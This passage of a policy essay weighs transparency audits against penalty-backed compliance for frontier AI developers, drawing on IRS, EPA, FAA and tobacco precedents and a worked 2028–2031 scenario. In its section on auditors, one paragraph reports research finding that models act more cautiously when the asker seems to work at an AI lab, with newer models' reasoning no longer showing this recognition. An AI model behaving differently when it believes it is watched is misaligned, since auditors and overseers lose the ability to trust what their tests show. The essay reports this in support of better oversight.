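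There are too few frontier developers to sample companies this way, but a regulator could sample their safety claims. If auditors checked 50 random claims and found five false, the share of all claims that are false would probably be between 3% and 22%. With 200 claims and 20 false ones, the range narrows to between 6% and 15%. The regulator could also compare types of claim. Claims about a model's coding ability resemble wages, because customers can check them, while claims about models that only the company uses resemble cash income. A regulator might well find that it should concentrate enforcement on the second type.

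But the IRS kept enforcing tax law while it learned. Americans had been paying the modern income tax for about 50 years before the random audits began, and people selected at random still owe any tax they underpaid. The auditors also had the tax code to check returns against. So the precedent supports random audits more than it supports audits without penalties.

A government can easily lose interest in learning from audits. In 1995 the IRS cancelled a planned round of random audits after budget cuts and complaints about the burden on taxpayers. For years afterwards, it used formulas based on 1988 data to choose which returns to audit.

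### Would companies be more candid without penalties?

Supporters of transparency audits expect companies to show more to an auditor who can't get them fined. Aviation offers some support for this. Bommasani and colleagues point to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, in which NASA collects confidential safety incident reports for the FAA. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

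However, the FAA's rules still bind those pilots, and the agency can punish deliberate violations. ARI's blueprint similarly proposes binding standards and penalties for AI developers from the outset, but the government would never penalise a developer "for a truthful disclosure alone". If that promise keeps companies candid, regulators do not need to postpone enforcement to get honest disclosures.

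Companies have lawsuits to fear as well as regulators. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers in their products, because an opposing lawyer may later use the document in court. A transparency audit creates this kind of document. Fear of lawsuits seems to have kept some New York City employers from publishing their audits, even though the city set no pass mark.

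Companies sometimes decline to cooperate even when the examiner can't punish them. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic did not submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. One refusal is weak evidence of how companies would treat auditors in general, but it suggests that the first stage has to be compulsory.

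The ratchet effect is harder to deal with. Developers may withhold information if they expect audit findings to lead to new rules. Casper and colleagues reply that policymakers would adopt such rules because the evidence had persuaded them, which is the purpose of gathering it. This is a good answer to the complaint that the process would be unfair, but developers who expect new rules still have a reason to be guarded, whether or not they can be fined in the first year.

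### Auditors who are still learning

There is still no agreed definition of a rigorous AI audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs matching expertise for every role on the development team. Few organisations could assemble such a team today.

An auditor's test may partly measure how a model behaves with auditors. When researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking, the models were somewhat more cautious with people who seemed to work at an AI lab. The effect was small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the person.

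Audit errors matter more when a finding leads to a fine. Suppose 10 of every 100 safety claims are false, and auditors catch eight of those but also wrongly reject 10% of the true ones. They will reject 17 claims, nine of them true, so more than half the fines will fall on companies whose claims were true. If auditors wrongly reject only 2% of true claims, fewer than one fine in five will be a mistake. A mistaken report does a company much less harm than a mistaken fine, and the company can answer it in public. A period without fines would also let a regulator measure the error rate by having second teams repeat some of the work.

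ARI would instead have government examiners do all the work at first. Later, each developer would also hire an accredited private auditor for each type of risk, so that the regulator could compare the two sets of findings. In the last phase, two private auditors, one chosen by the government, would do most of the routine compliance checks. Officials would always decide for themselves whether a developer's framework was good enough.

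This would let private auditors practise without delaying enforcement. It assumes that officials can do the job now, but the US testing centre has nowhere near the staff or money it would need. The approach is still more realistic than it sounds, because there are only about five frontier developers. With so few companies, a government-run system could be faster to set up and more independent than a new private industry, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank.

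### Can regulators learn fast enough?

The main worry about a learning period is that models will change faster than regulators learn. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei worried that early policy actions were at least a year behind AI's progress. A regulator that spends two years learning how to audit today's models may end up with a good standard for models that are no longer in use.

Waiting may also produce misleading evidence. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew, and that this record made it easier for engineers to neglect warnings. Nine safe flights can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a 28% chance of disaster on each flight. An AI regulator that waits for incidents before judging which developers are careless has the same problem, because a short record without incidents is weak evidence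 that a developer is careful.

An auditor can report problems before they cause an incident. One who had read the Challenger engineers' warnings could have reported them before the shuttle's last launch. This is a point in favour of transparency audits, although someone would still have needed the authority to stop the launch.

Supporters of compulsory pre-deployment audits want to bar developers from releasing a model until an independent auditor finds that it meets an external standard. They argue that more information can't solve a problem of competition. Suppose two developers both learn that their new models are risky. If one delays its release, it loses customers to the other, so both may go ahead. If the law delays both, neither loses customers to the other. A published audit could help only if customers cared enough about the finding to leave whichever company ignored it.

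They also argue that binding standards create the science needed to apply them. Drug regulation fits this fairly well. In 1938, Congress began requiring evidence of safety before a drug could go on sale. That was ten years before the British streptomycin trial often called the first modern randomised drug trial. But the original rule was weak. A company could sell its drug after 60 days if officials had not objected, and Congress did not require explicit approval until 1962.

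AI companies have proposed both versions. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) gives the US testing centre a larger role. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the centre could not block a model under this plan, and that a developer could release one if the centre missed its deadline. A week later, Anthropic asked for governments to have the power to block dangerous models.

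Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* argued that safety practices were still at an early stage, so a law should set minimum transparency standards that left room for those practices to develop. By June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, Anthropic no longer considered transparency alone sufficient, because it thought capabilities were about to improve rapidly.

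Officials with the power to block a model must still decide how dangerous is too dangerous. If tests can't settle this, they will have to block models on weak evidence or let nearly everything through. It may be possible to introduce the powers separately, letting officials issue emergency orders against obvious and imminent dangers from the beginning and set detailed pass marks later.

### Will the second stage ever come?

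A weak first stage could also become permanent. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of tobacco. By 1964 the US government had formally linked smoking to lung cancer, but cigarette companies lobbied for a mild warning, and from 1966 each pack carried a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The weaker federal rules overrode efforts by states such as South Dakota, which had considered requiring a skull and crossbones. Much of what the companies knew came out only through lawsuits, which ended in a settlement in 1998.

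The Institute for Security and Technology sees a similar danger in OpenAI's June blueprint. Congress can override state laws with a single sentence, but test methods, definitions and qualified assessors will take years to develop. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, for example, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. If Congress starts with the override, the state rules will disappear before the federal ones can work.

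Ziosi and co-authors clearly don't intend SB 53 to be permanent, but a later legislature is not obliged to agree. In finance, 69 years passed between the first disclosure law and public oversight of auditors. Supporters of a staged regime can answer this objection only by writing the second stage into the original law.

### When a published audit makes things worse

Some scholars worry about "transparency washing", in which companies disclose a great deal but nothing substantial changes. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge this concern. They also want companies to disclose how long outside testers had, how much access they got and who paid them, because people may take a test before release as an assurance of safety.

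An audit can do harm if people rely on it too much. Suppose auditors find a fraction d of serious flaws and developers fix all of those. The reports also reassure people, so that use of the models grows by a factor g. The harm that remains, as a multiple of the original harm, is

(1 − d) × g

If auditors find 40% of flaws and use of the system doubles, the audits increase harm by 20%, because 60% of the flaws remain and the system is used twice as much. With the same growth in use, auditors who find 80% of flaws reduce harm by 60%. The same calculation applies to a regulator that sees a clean report and relaxes its own checks.

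This is a serious objection to weak audits, but it is not specific to transparency audits. A pass mark probably reassures people more than a report that lists what the auditor found and could not examine. The peanut plant behind a deadly salmonella outbreak was rated "superior". If auditors miss most problems, penalizing the few they find may make the public trust the developers that pass even more.

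A transparency audit can also mislead people by omission. Readers may assume that someone will act on a bad finding when nobody has the power to. Auditors could reduce this risk by stating on the report's first page that they did not judge whether the model was safe.

### Can an audit without a standard conclude anything?

In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote that transparency "will continue to fall short" unless Congress adds binding standards. They want the government to set these standards because they don't trust companies to write their own. In its blueprint, ARI argues that there are no standards if companies define safety on their own terms.

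This claim is too strong when applied to audits. An auditor who compares a company's statements with its records can conclude that a statement was false, as with the skipped cyber test. But the auditor can't judge whether the promised test was any good, or compare a company that promised a lot with one that promised little. A transparency audit can therefore support useful conclusions about honesty, but much weaker ones about safety.

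Some opponents of compulsory audits cite the same lack of standards. BSA, formerly the Business Software Alliance, represents software companies. Its *Enhancing AI Accountability*, published in October 2024, argues that governments should not require third-party audits until there are consensus-based international standards. For now, BSA would rely on companies' own impact assessments, which regulators could request during an investigation.

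BSA gives several other reasons. Few auditors understand complex AI systems, and a company's own staff may know them better. Sharing data with auditors can expose trade secrets and personal information. Smaller companies may not be able to afford an audit. BSA does not rule out audits forever, and it does not object to voluntary ones.

Some of these points are weaker for frontier developers. BSA was writing about AI in many industries, whereas the recent laws and bills apply mainly to a handful of very large companies that can easily afford audits. Auditors can examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises. Internal assessments suffer from the problem that audits are meant to solve, and a regulator may never ask for them if it doesn't know anything is wrong.

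BSA's point about standards is stronger, but it applies mainly to compliance audits. Consensus could also take a very long time, because companies that dislike audits would have a reason not to agree. Standards are more likely to come from auditors trying different methods and comparing the results.

OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, called for compulsory national safety rules that include independent assessment and wrote that "the greater risk now is waiting too long" to take a first step. Less than a week later, OpenAI endorsed the audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act, the first time the company had backed a federal audit mandate, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

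Lehane says the recent jump in capabilities led OpenAI to support some bills it had not endorsed before. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) offers the less flattering explanation that a large developer already does everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller one would have to build a department to comply. Lehane wants the rules to apply only to the few best-funded laboratories, which would protect start-ups but not necessarily a new rival at the frontier. Both explanations could be true. OpenAI's support is good evidence that large developers can tolerate audits, but it does little to show that the audits would be demanding.

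### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Much of this argument is about facts that nobody has measured yet.

| Disputed fact | Result that favours transparency first | Result that favours penalties from the start |
|---|---|---|
| How fast regulators learn | A year of audits shows which tests predict real problems | The lessons are out of date before anyone can use them |
| How penalties affect candour | Companies hide more once fines begin | Companies stay open if honest disclosures are protected |
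| How often auditors are wrong | Second teams overturn many findings | Second teams confirm nearly all of them |
| What companies do after a bad report | They fix the problem without a fine | They carry on as before |
| How easily standards change | Outdated rules stay in force for years | Regulators replace them on schedule |

Ziosi and co-authors would have reason to want earlier penalties if developers kept leaving published findings unfixed, or if legislators did not act on good evidence. ARI would have reason to accept a slower start if government examiners kept disagreeing about whether the same developer's precautions were adequate. BSA's position would be much harder to defend if separate audit teams usually agreed without an international standard.

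Transparency audits could supply several of these facts, but they can't show how companies behave once they face fines. A regulator could learn more by attaching penalties to some duties and not others, then comparing how open companies are about each. The answers would still be rough because there are so few developers.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that a frontier model will cause $100 billion of damage, and that early penalties would prevent half of that risk but delay useful products. A two-year stage without penalties would then add about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of disaster, or $100 million in expected damage. One person may think the added risk is worth accepting for better rules and earlier access to new medicines, while another may think that no company should impose even a small risk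 of disaster on people who never agreed to it.

People also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what existing technology allows. Casper and colleagues worry that demands for proof give industry an excuse for delay, as they did with tobacco and fossil fuels. When the evidence is unclear, the first approach tends to let a developer go ahead, while the second tends to require it to show that its model is safe. Audits can reduce the number of unclear cases, but legislators have to decide how to handle the rest.

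## What must be enforceable from the first day, and what should trigger the next stage?

Even a regime that forgives bad safety practices must penalize developers from the first day if they refuse an audit, deny the auditor access, fail to keep records, lie or don't publish the result. Otherwise, a developer that expects an unflattering report would avoid the audit.

If developers can decline an audit, the ones with the most to hide probably will. Developers could also avoid an audit by deciding that the law doesn't apply to them, as employers in New York City could, so the regulator has to name the companies the law covers.

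Without a right of access, the auditor sees only what the company selects, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did at first.

Unless developers have to keep logs, one that skipped a test can say that it ran the test and deleted the file. Anthropic could discover its months-old break-in only because it had kept the transcripts. A Brookings researcher quoted in NTIA's *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) says that many US agencies have no authority to make companies keep code, models and documentation, or to subpoena them.

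Auditors can't yet check most of what a company tells them, so lying to them has to carry a heavy penalty. The penalty should apply only to deliberate lies, because an engineer who fears a fine for misremembering a date will say as little as possible.

If the company can keep the report private, the worst reports will disappear. The auditor should therefore send the report to the regulator directly.

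Even in a regime meant to be gentle, the fines for breaking these duties have to be large. Suppose an honest report would cost a developer $50 million in lost business. If the penalty for refusing the auditor is a one-time fine of $1 million, the developer will refuse. A fine of $1 million a day would exceed the loss in about seven weeks.

### Should the state punish what the audit finds?

The developer that skipped its cyber test gained $10 million by launching on time. Suppose a court could take back the $10 million and add a $5 million penalty, and that the auditor has a 25% chance of finding the skipped test on its own. The developer can tell the auditor or keep quiet.

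The regulator could use any finding in full, waive the punishment for developers that confess but still take back their gain, or give developers that confess complete immunity. The costs below exclude publicity.

| Rule | Cost of confessing | Expected cost of hiding | What the developer does | Profit from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full use | $15 million | $3.75 million | Hides it | $6.25 million |
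| Reduced penalty, $5 million punishment | $10 million | $3.75 million | Hides it | $6.25 million |
| Reduced penalty, $35 million punishment | $10 million | $11.25 million | Confesses | None |
| Immunity | None | $3.75 million | Confesses | $10 million |

Immunity gets developers to be candid, but it lets them take the shortcut without penalty. Reduced penalties also get them to be candid and remove the profit from the shortcut, but only if the punishment for hiding the problem is more than $30 million. A $2.5 million punishment would be enough if the auditor had an 80% chance of finding the problem.

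A $35 million punishment would also deter the shortcut under full use, because the developer would expect to lose $11.25 million to gain $10 million. But a developer that broke a rule by accident and later discovered the violation would still hide it, since confessing would cost the full $35 million.

### The Environmental Protection Agency's bargain

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered reduced penalties since the 1990s under its Audit Policy, revised in *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000). A company that finds its own violation can avoid the entire punitive part of the fine, though the agency can still recover what the company gained by breaking the law. The company must report the violation within 21 days of discovering it, normally fix it within 60 days, prevent a recurrence and cooperate. If it found the violation by chance rather than through an audit or a compliance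 system, the punitive part is reduced by 75% instead. This gives companies a reason to look for problems, which partly offsets the incentive to stay ignorant.

Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations under the EPA's Audit Policy between 1995 and 2020, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *A Look at EPA's Audit Policy and Voluntary Self-Disclosure*. Many of the early disclosures were minor. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared about 3,400 violations from Audit Policy cases between 1994 and 1999 with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations, compared with 17% of those the EPA found. The telephone company GTE, for example, disclosed 511 failures to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. The average fine, before any discount, was $5,674 for disclosed violations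 and $17,800 in the EPA's ordinary administrative cases.

Some companies may have confessed to small violations to distract the agency from large ones. Pfaff and Sanchirico also offer a simpler explanation, that a company can expect to save money by confessing when the punitive share of the fine is larger than the chance of going undetected. In GTE's case the punitive part was $2.38 million, about 98% of the total, so confessing made sense if the company saw more than about a 2% chance of being caught. Serious pollution often saves a company much more money, and the agency can still claim those savings after a confession, so the company has less reason to confess.

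The skipped cyber test is closer to serious pollution than to GTE's batteries. With a $10 million gain and a $5 million punishment, the punitive share is a third of the total penalty, so the developer would confess only if it thought the auditor had more than a two-thirds chance of finding out. Under a copy of the Audit Policy, developers could therefore disclose plenty of late paperwork to an AI regulator but few dangerous shortcuts.

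Other evidence is more favourable. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted their attention away from these companies, which the results suggest was reasonable. But an earlier version of the paper found strong evidence of improvement only among facilities with clean records. An AI regulator should probably not relax its checks on a developer with a poor record just because the developer has disclosed a violation.

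EPA's policy excludes violations that a company discovers through monitoring or audits the law requires, a condition that would cause trouble in a compulsory audit. EPA relaxes this condition for a facility's new owner, who can still get relief by disclosing a violation before the first required check. An AI law could similarly forgive old problems that a developer discloses before its first audit.

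The other difficulty is that the 21-day clock starts when any employee has good reason to believe there was a violation. It would have started the day the manager skipped the test, and the directors might learn of the problem months too late to qualify. Starting the clock when the directors find out would fix this but also reward a company for keeping bad news from them. Forgiveness before the first audit avoids the problem for old violations, and the stricter clock can apply afterwards.

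Reduced penalties also lose their appeal if the full penalty is unlikely. In December 2025 the agency's enforcement office issued a "Compliance First" memo that shifted its policy away from enforcement, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating EPA's New Enforcement Playbook* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *How EPA’s Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses* gives two reasons for businesses to keep auditing themselves when the government brings fewer cases. The first is that prompt compliance is good governance. That will mainly persuade companies already inclined to comply. The second is that disclosure can reduce the risk of state enforcement.

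Governments still like the idea of lower fines for self-reporting. In October 2026, US officials began a pilot in which health care organisations that report their own violations of the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, may pay less than half the usual fines (Appel, 2026, *DOJ, HHS launch self-disclosure pilot for health FCA violations*).

### Aviation protects the person who speaks up

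Aviation comes closer to immunity. Besides the confidential system that NASA runs, many aviation companies have their own reporting programmes under the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020). An employee reports a safety problem to a committee of a company manager, an FAA inspector and, usually, an employee representative. If the committee accepts the report, the FAA takes no action against the employee, who must complete any retraining or other correction. If the members can't agree about an apparent violation, the FAA inspector decides whether to accept the report.

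The protection has limits. The committee excludes reports of reckless or intentional violations, crimes, drug or alcohol abuse, and deliberate falsification. The FAA can also investigate an incident using evidence from another source, even if an employee has reported it.

The immunity protects the employee. The FAA can deal with the airline's own violations through a separate disclosure programme, which requires the company to fix the cause. An AI law could copy this division, protecting the engineers who explained the skipped test from punishment while still holding their employer responsible for it.

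Aviation's secrecy would be harder to copy. The law keeps much of this information from the public, which probably explains some of the candour, whereas a transparency audit exists to publish its findings. The auditor can leave out employees' names, but the company will still know that the public will read about its mistake.

Evidence on whether forgiveness works is also limited. In 2015 the FAA began to favour training and counselling over penalties for unintentional violations across its work. AIN's *GAO Seeks Better Oversight of FAA's Compliance Approach* (2020) reports that the FAA's administrative actions fell from about 6,000 a year in 2012 to about 2,000. But five years after the change, the FAA still had not assessed whether the new approach was improving safety, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2020). An AI regulator should decide before it starts how to measure whether forgiveness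 works.

### What to forgive, and what never to forgive

Reduced penalties would be hard to set in a first stage, because the regulator would have to calculate what a developer gained by launching a few weeks early. The regulator could instead forgive each type of failure once. At the start of every audit, the developer would list every departure from its safety framework that it knew about. It would pay no fine for anything on the list, but it would have to fix each problem and could not be forgiven for the same type of failure again. Deliberately leaving something off the list would count as lying to the auditor and carry a fine large enough to make hiding failures unprofitable.

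This would let every developer take one shortcut of each kind without penalty, which is a drawback. It would also be more lenient than aviation, where a manager who knowingly broke a rule would get no protection. The leniency is easier to defend while the rule is only a promise the company wrote for itself. In California, where breaking a framework already carries a fine, legislators would have to suspend the fine or let the regulator waive it.

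Some conduct should never qualify. The EPA excludes violations that cause serious actual harm, may create an imminent danger, break an existing order, or repeat a similar violation at the same facility within three years. NASA gives no confidentiality to reports of accidents or crimes. For AI, the equivalent list would include:

- serious harm to people outside the company
- releasing a model that the developer knows has crossed its own danger threshold, without the promised safeguards
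- lying to the auditor, destroying records or punishing staff who talk
- defying an emergency order
- repeating a failure that an earlier audit reported.

Victims should also keep their right to sue, because a bargain between a company and the state should not give away other people's claims. The EPA opposes state laws that keep companies' audits secret, partly because those laws hide evidence from people who were harmed.

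These exclusions make companies least willing to volunteer the worst problems. By 2000 the EPA had never used its exclusions for serious harm or imminent danger to reject a disclosure, possibly because few companies had disclosed anything that bad. The law therefore needs a separate duty to report serious incidents, with a penalty for failing to do so. The regulator must also be able to restrict a dangerous model immediately, even if it learned of the danger from the company's own disclosure, because stopping the danger is not a punishment.

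### Five possible triggers

A **fixed date** is predictable and doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. But it may arrive before the regulator knows what to require, so the law needs a fallback standard that takes effect if nothing better exists by then.

Requiring a set number of audit cycles before the next stage guarantees some experience. Two cycles are much better than one, because the second shows whether developers fixed the problems found in the first.

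Agreement between auditors is the most direct measure of whether findings are reliable enough to justify a fine. Two teams examine the same company without seeing each other's conclusions, and the regulator compares them. The share of reported problems that both teams found is a better measure than their overall rate of agreement, which can be high by chance. If each team approved 95% of a developer's claims at random, they would agree about 90% of the time, but only about 1 in 39 of the problems reported by either team would be reported by both.

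Publishing the criteria lets developers know what the next stage will require, which is only fair before anyone is fined. But auditors may still apply the criteria inconsistently.

Using a **serious incident** as the trigger would tie the next stage to danger rather than to the regulator's readiness. Brundage and colleagues already want incidents and major releases to trigger new reviews. But if only an incident could trigger compliance, compliance would come too late for that incident's victims.

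The law could sensibly set a deadline for the next stage and let the other triggers bring it forward but never push it back.

### Five developers over four years

Suppose a law takes effect on January 1, 2028, and covers five developers, A to E. The regulator assigns the auditors. Compliance audits begin on January 1, 2030, whatever the regulator has learned by then.

| Year | What auditors examine | What the public sees | What the state can punish |
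|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Whether each developer kept to its framework and told the public the truth | A redacted report on each developer, and any refusal of access | Breaches of the five basic duties; conduct that never qualifies for forgiveness |
| 2029 | The same, plus repairs. Second teams recheck 20 conclusions at each developer | Reports, repairs and how often the teams disagreed. Criteria by July 1 | The same, including any repeat of a failure reported in 2028 |
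| 2030 | Compliance with the criteria, or with the fallback standard | A conclusion on each requirement | The same, plus any breach of the requirements |
| 2031 | Compliance, plus a transparency audit of any newly discovered hazard | The same, and a review of how well the criteria worked | The same, with higher fines for repeats |

The fallback standard could require each developer to run, on the exact model it releases, every safety test that at least three of the five developers ran in 2028. Each developer would also have to keep the logs and let an outsider repeat a sample of the tests. Regulators could enforce these requirements before the science of AI evaluation is settled.

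The second teams would recheck 100 conclusions in total. If they confirmed 90, the true rate would probably be between 82% and 95%. If they confirmed 18 out of 20 at a single developer, the range would be about 68% to 99%, so the regulator should pool the results before relying on them. If the teams agreed about most of the problems in one area, such as cyber testing, compliance could begin there before 2030. After a serious incident, the regulator would order a new audit within 30 days and could start enforcing the relevant requirements at all five developers.

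**Developer A skips a test.** In February 2028, A reuses an old cyber result and releases its new model. The auditor arrives in June and asks for the list of known departures. If A includes the skipped test, it pays no fine, but it has to correct its public statement at once and run the test within 60 days. The auditor publishes the finding and later the result. (The PCAOB gives audit firms a year to repair some faults in private, but that would be too long here, because customers are already using the model.)

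If the test shows that the model can break into well-defended networks, A still pays no fine for having skipped it. But A now knows about the danger, so it can't keep selling the model without the safeguards it promised. The regulator can restrict the model if the danger is imminent.

If A's managers leave the test off the list and the auditor finds the gap in the logs, A pays a fine for lying. In the earlier example, that fine had to exceed $30 million. If A skips the test again in 2029, it pays a fine for the repeat, even though the other developers could still be forgiven for a first such failure.

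In mid-May 2028, Developer E refuses to let its auditor see the test logs of an unreleased model, saying they contain trade secrets. The auditor tells the regulator the same day. An arbitrator has 14 days to decide whether E has a good reason and whether a small team could read the logs at E's offices instead.

If E loses and still refuses, it owes $1 million for each day since the first refusal, or about $230 million by the end of the year. Charging from the first day stops E from using the dispute to stall, and E owes nothing if it wins. The regulator also publishes the refusal and immediately moves E to compliance audits.

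Among other responses to noncompliance, Homewood and colleagues consider delaying certain actions until the company complies in key areas. The regulator could block E's next release this way. But E may be using the model only for its own research, so the order would also have to cover internal use.

### How each trigger could fail

Companies can lobby to move a fixed date, and governments often agree. GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency* (November 2026) describes a new EPA rule that delayed a compliance date for facilities' plans to deal with hazardous substances. EPA's *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026) would also allow more time to meet limits on two chemicals in drinking water. A date set in statute, like the one in Illinois, is harder to move than one set by an agency. But legislators can still change the law, as Congress did when it permanently exempted smaller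 companies from audits of their internal controls.

If the next stage starts only after two completed audit cycles, one developer can delay it for everyone by dragging out its audit. In the example, E's refusal would have postponed compliance for A to D as well. The law should start the next stage after a set number of calendar years, whether or not every audit is finished.

Developers could prevent agreement between auditors by disputing every finding or giving the two teams different records. Auditors who expect to earn more from compliance audits may instead stick to easy questions on which any two teams would agree. The regulator should choose both the teams and the conclusions they recheck.

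Criteria are easy to delay because an agency can ask for another round of comments. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness, since its adequacy assessments would start only after officials had licensed the first verification organisation. A fallback standard removes the benefit of stalling, but developers could weaken it by running fewer tests in the year whose testing it copies. In the example, three of the five developers would have to drop a test they all now run, and the 2028 audits would show this.

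An incident trigger gives a developer another reason to hide an incident or to argue that it falls below the threshold. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, revealed the July attack, so the law should let victims and employees, as well as developers, set off the trigger.
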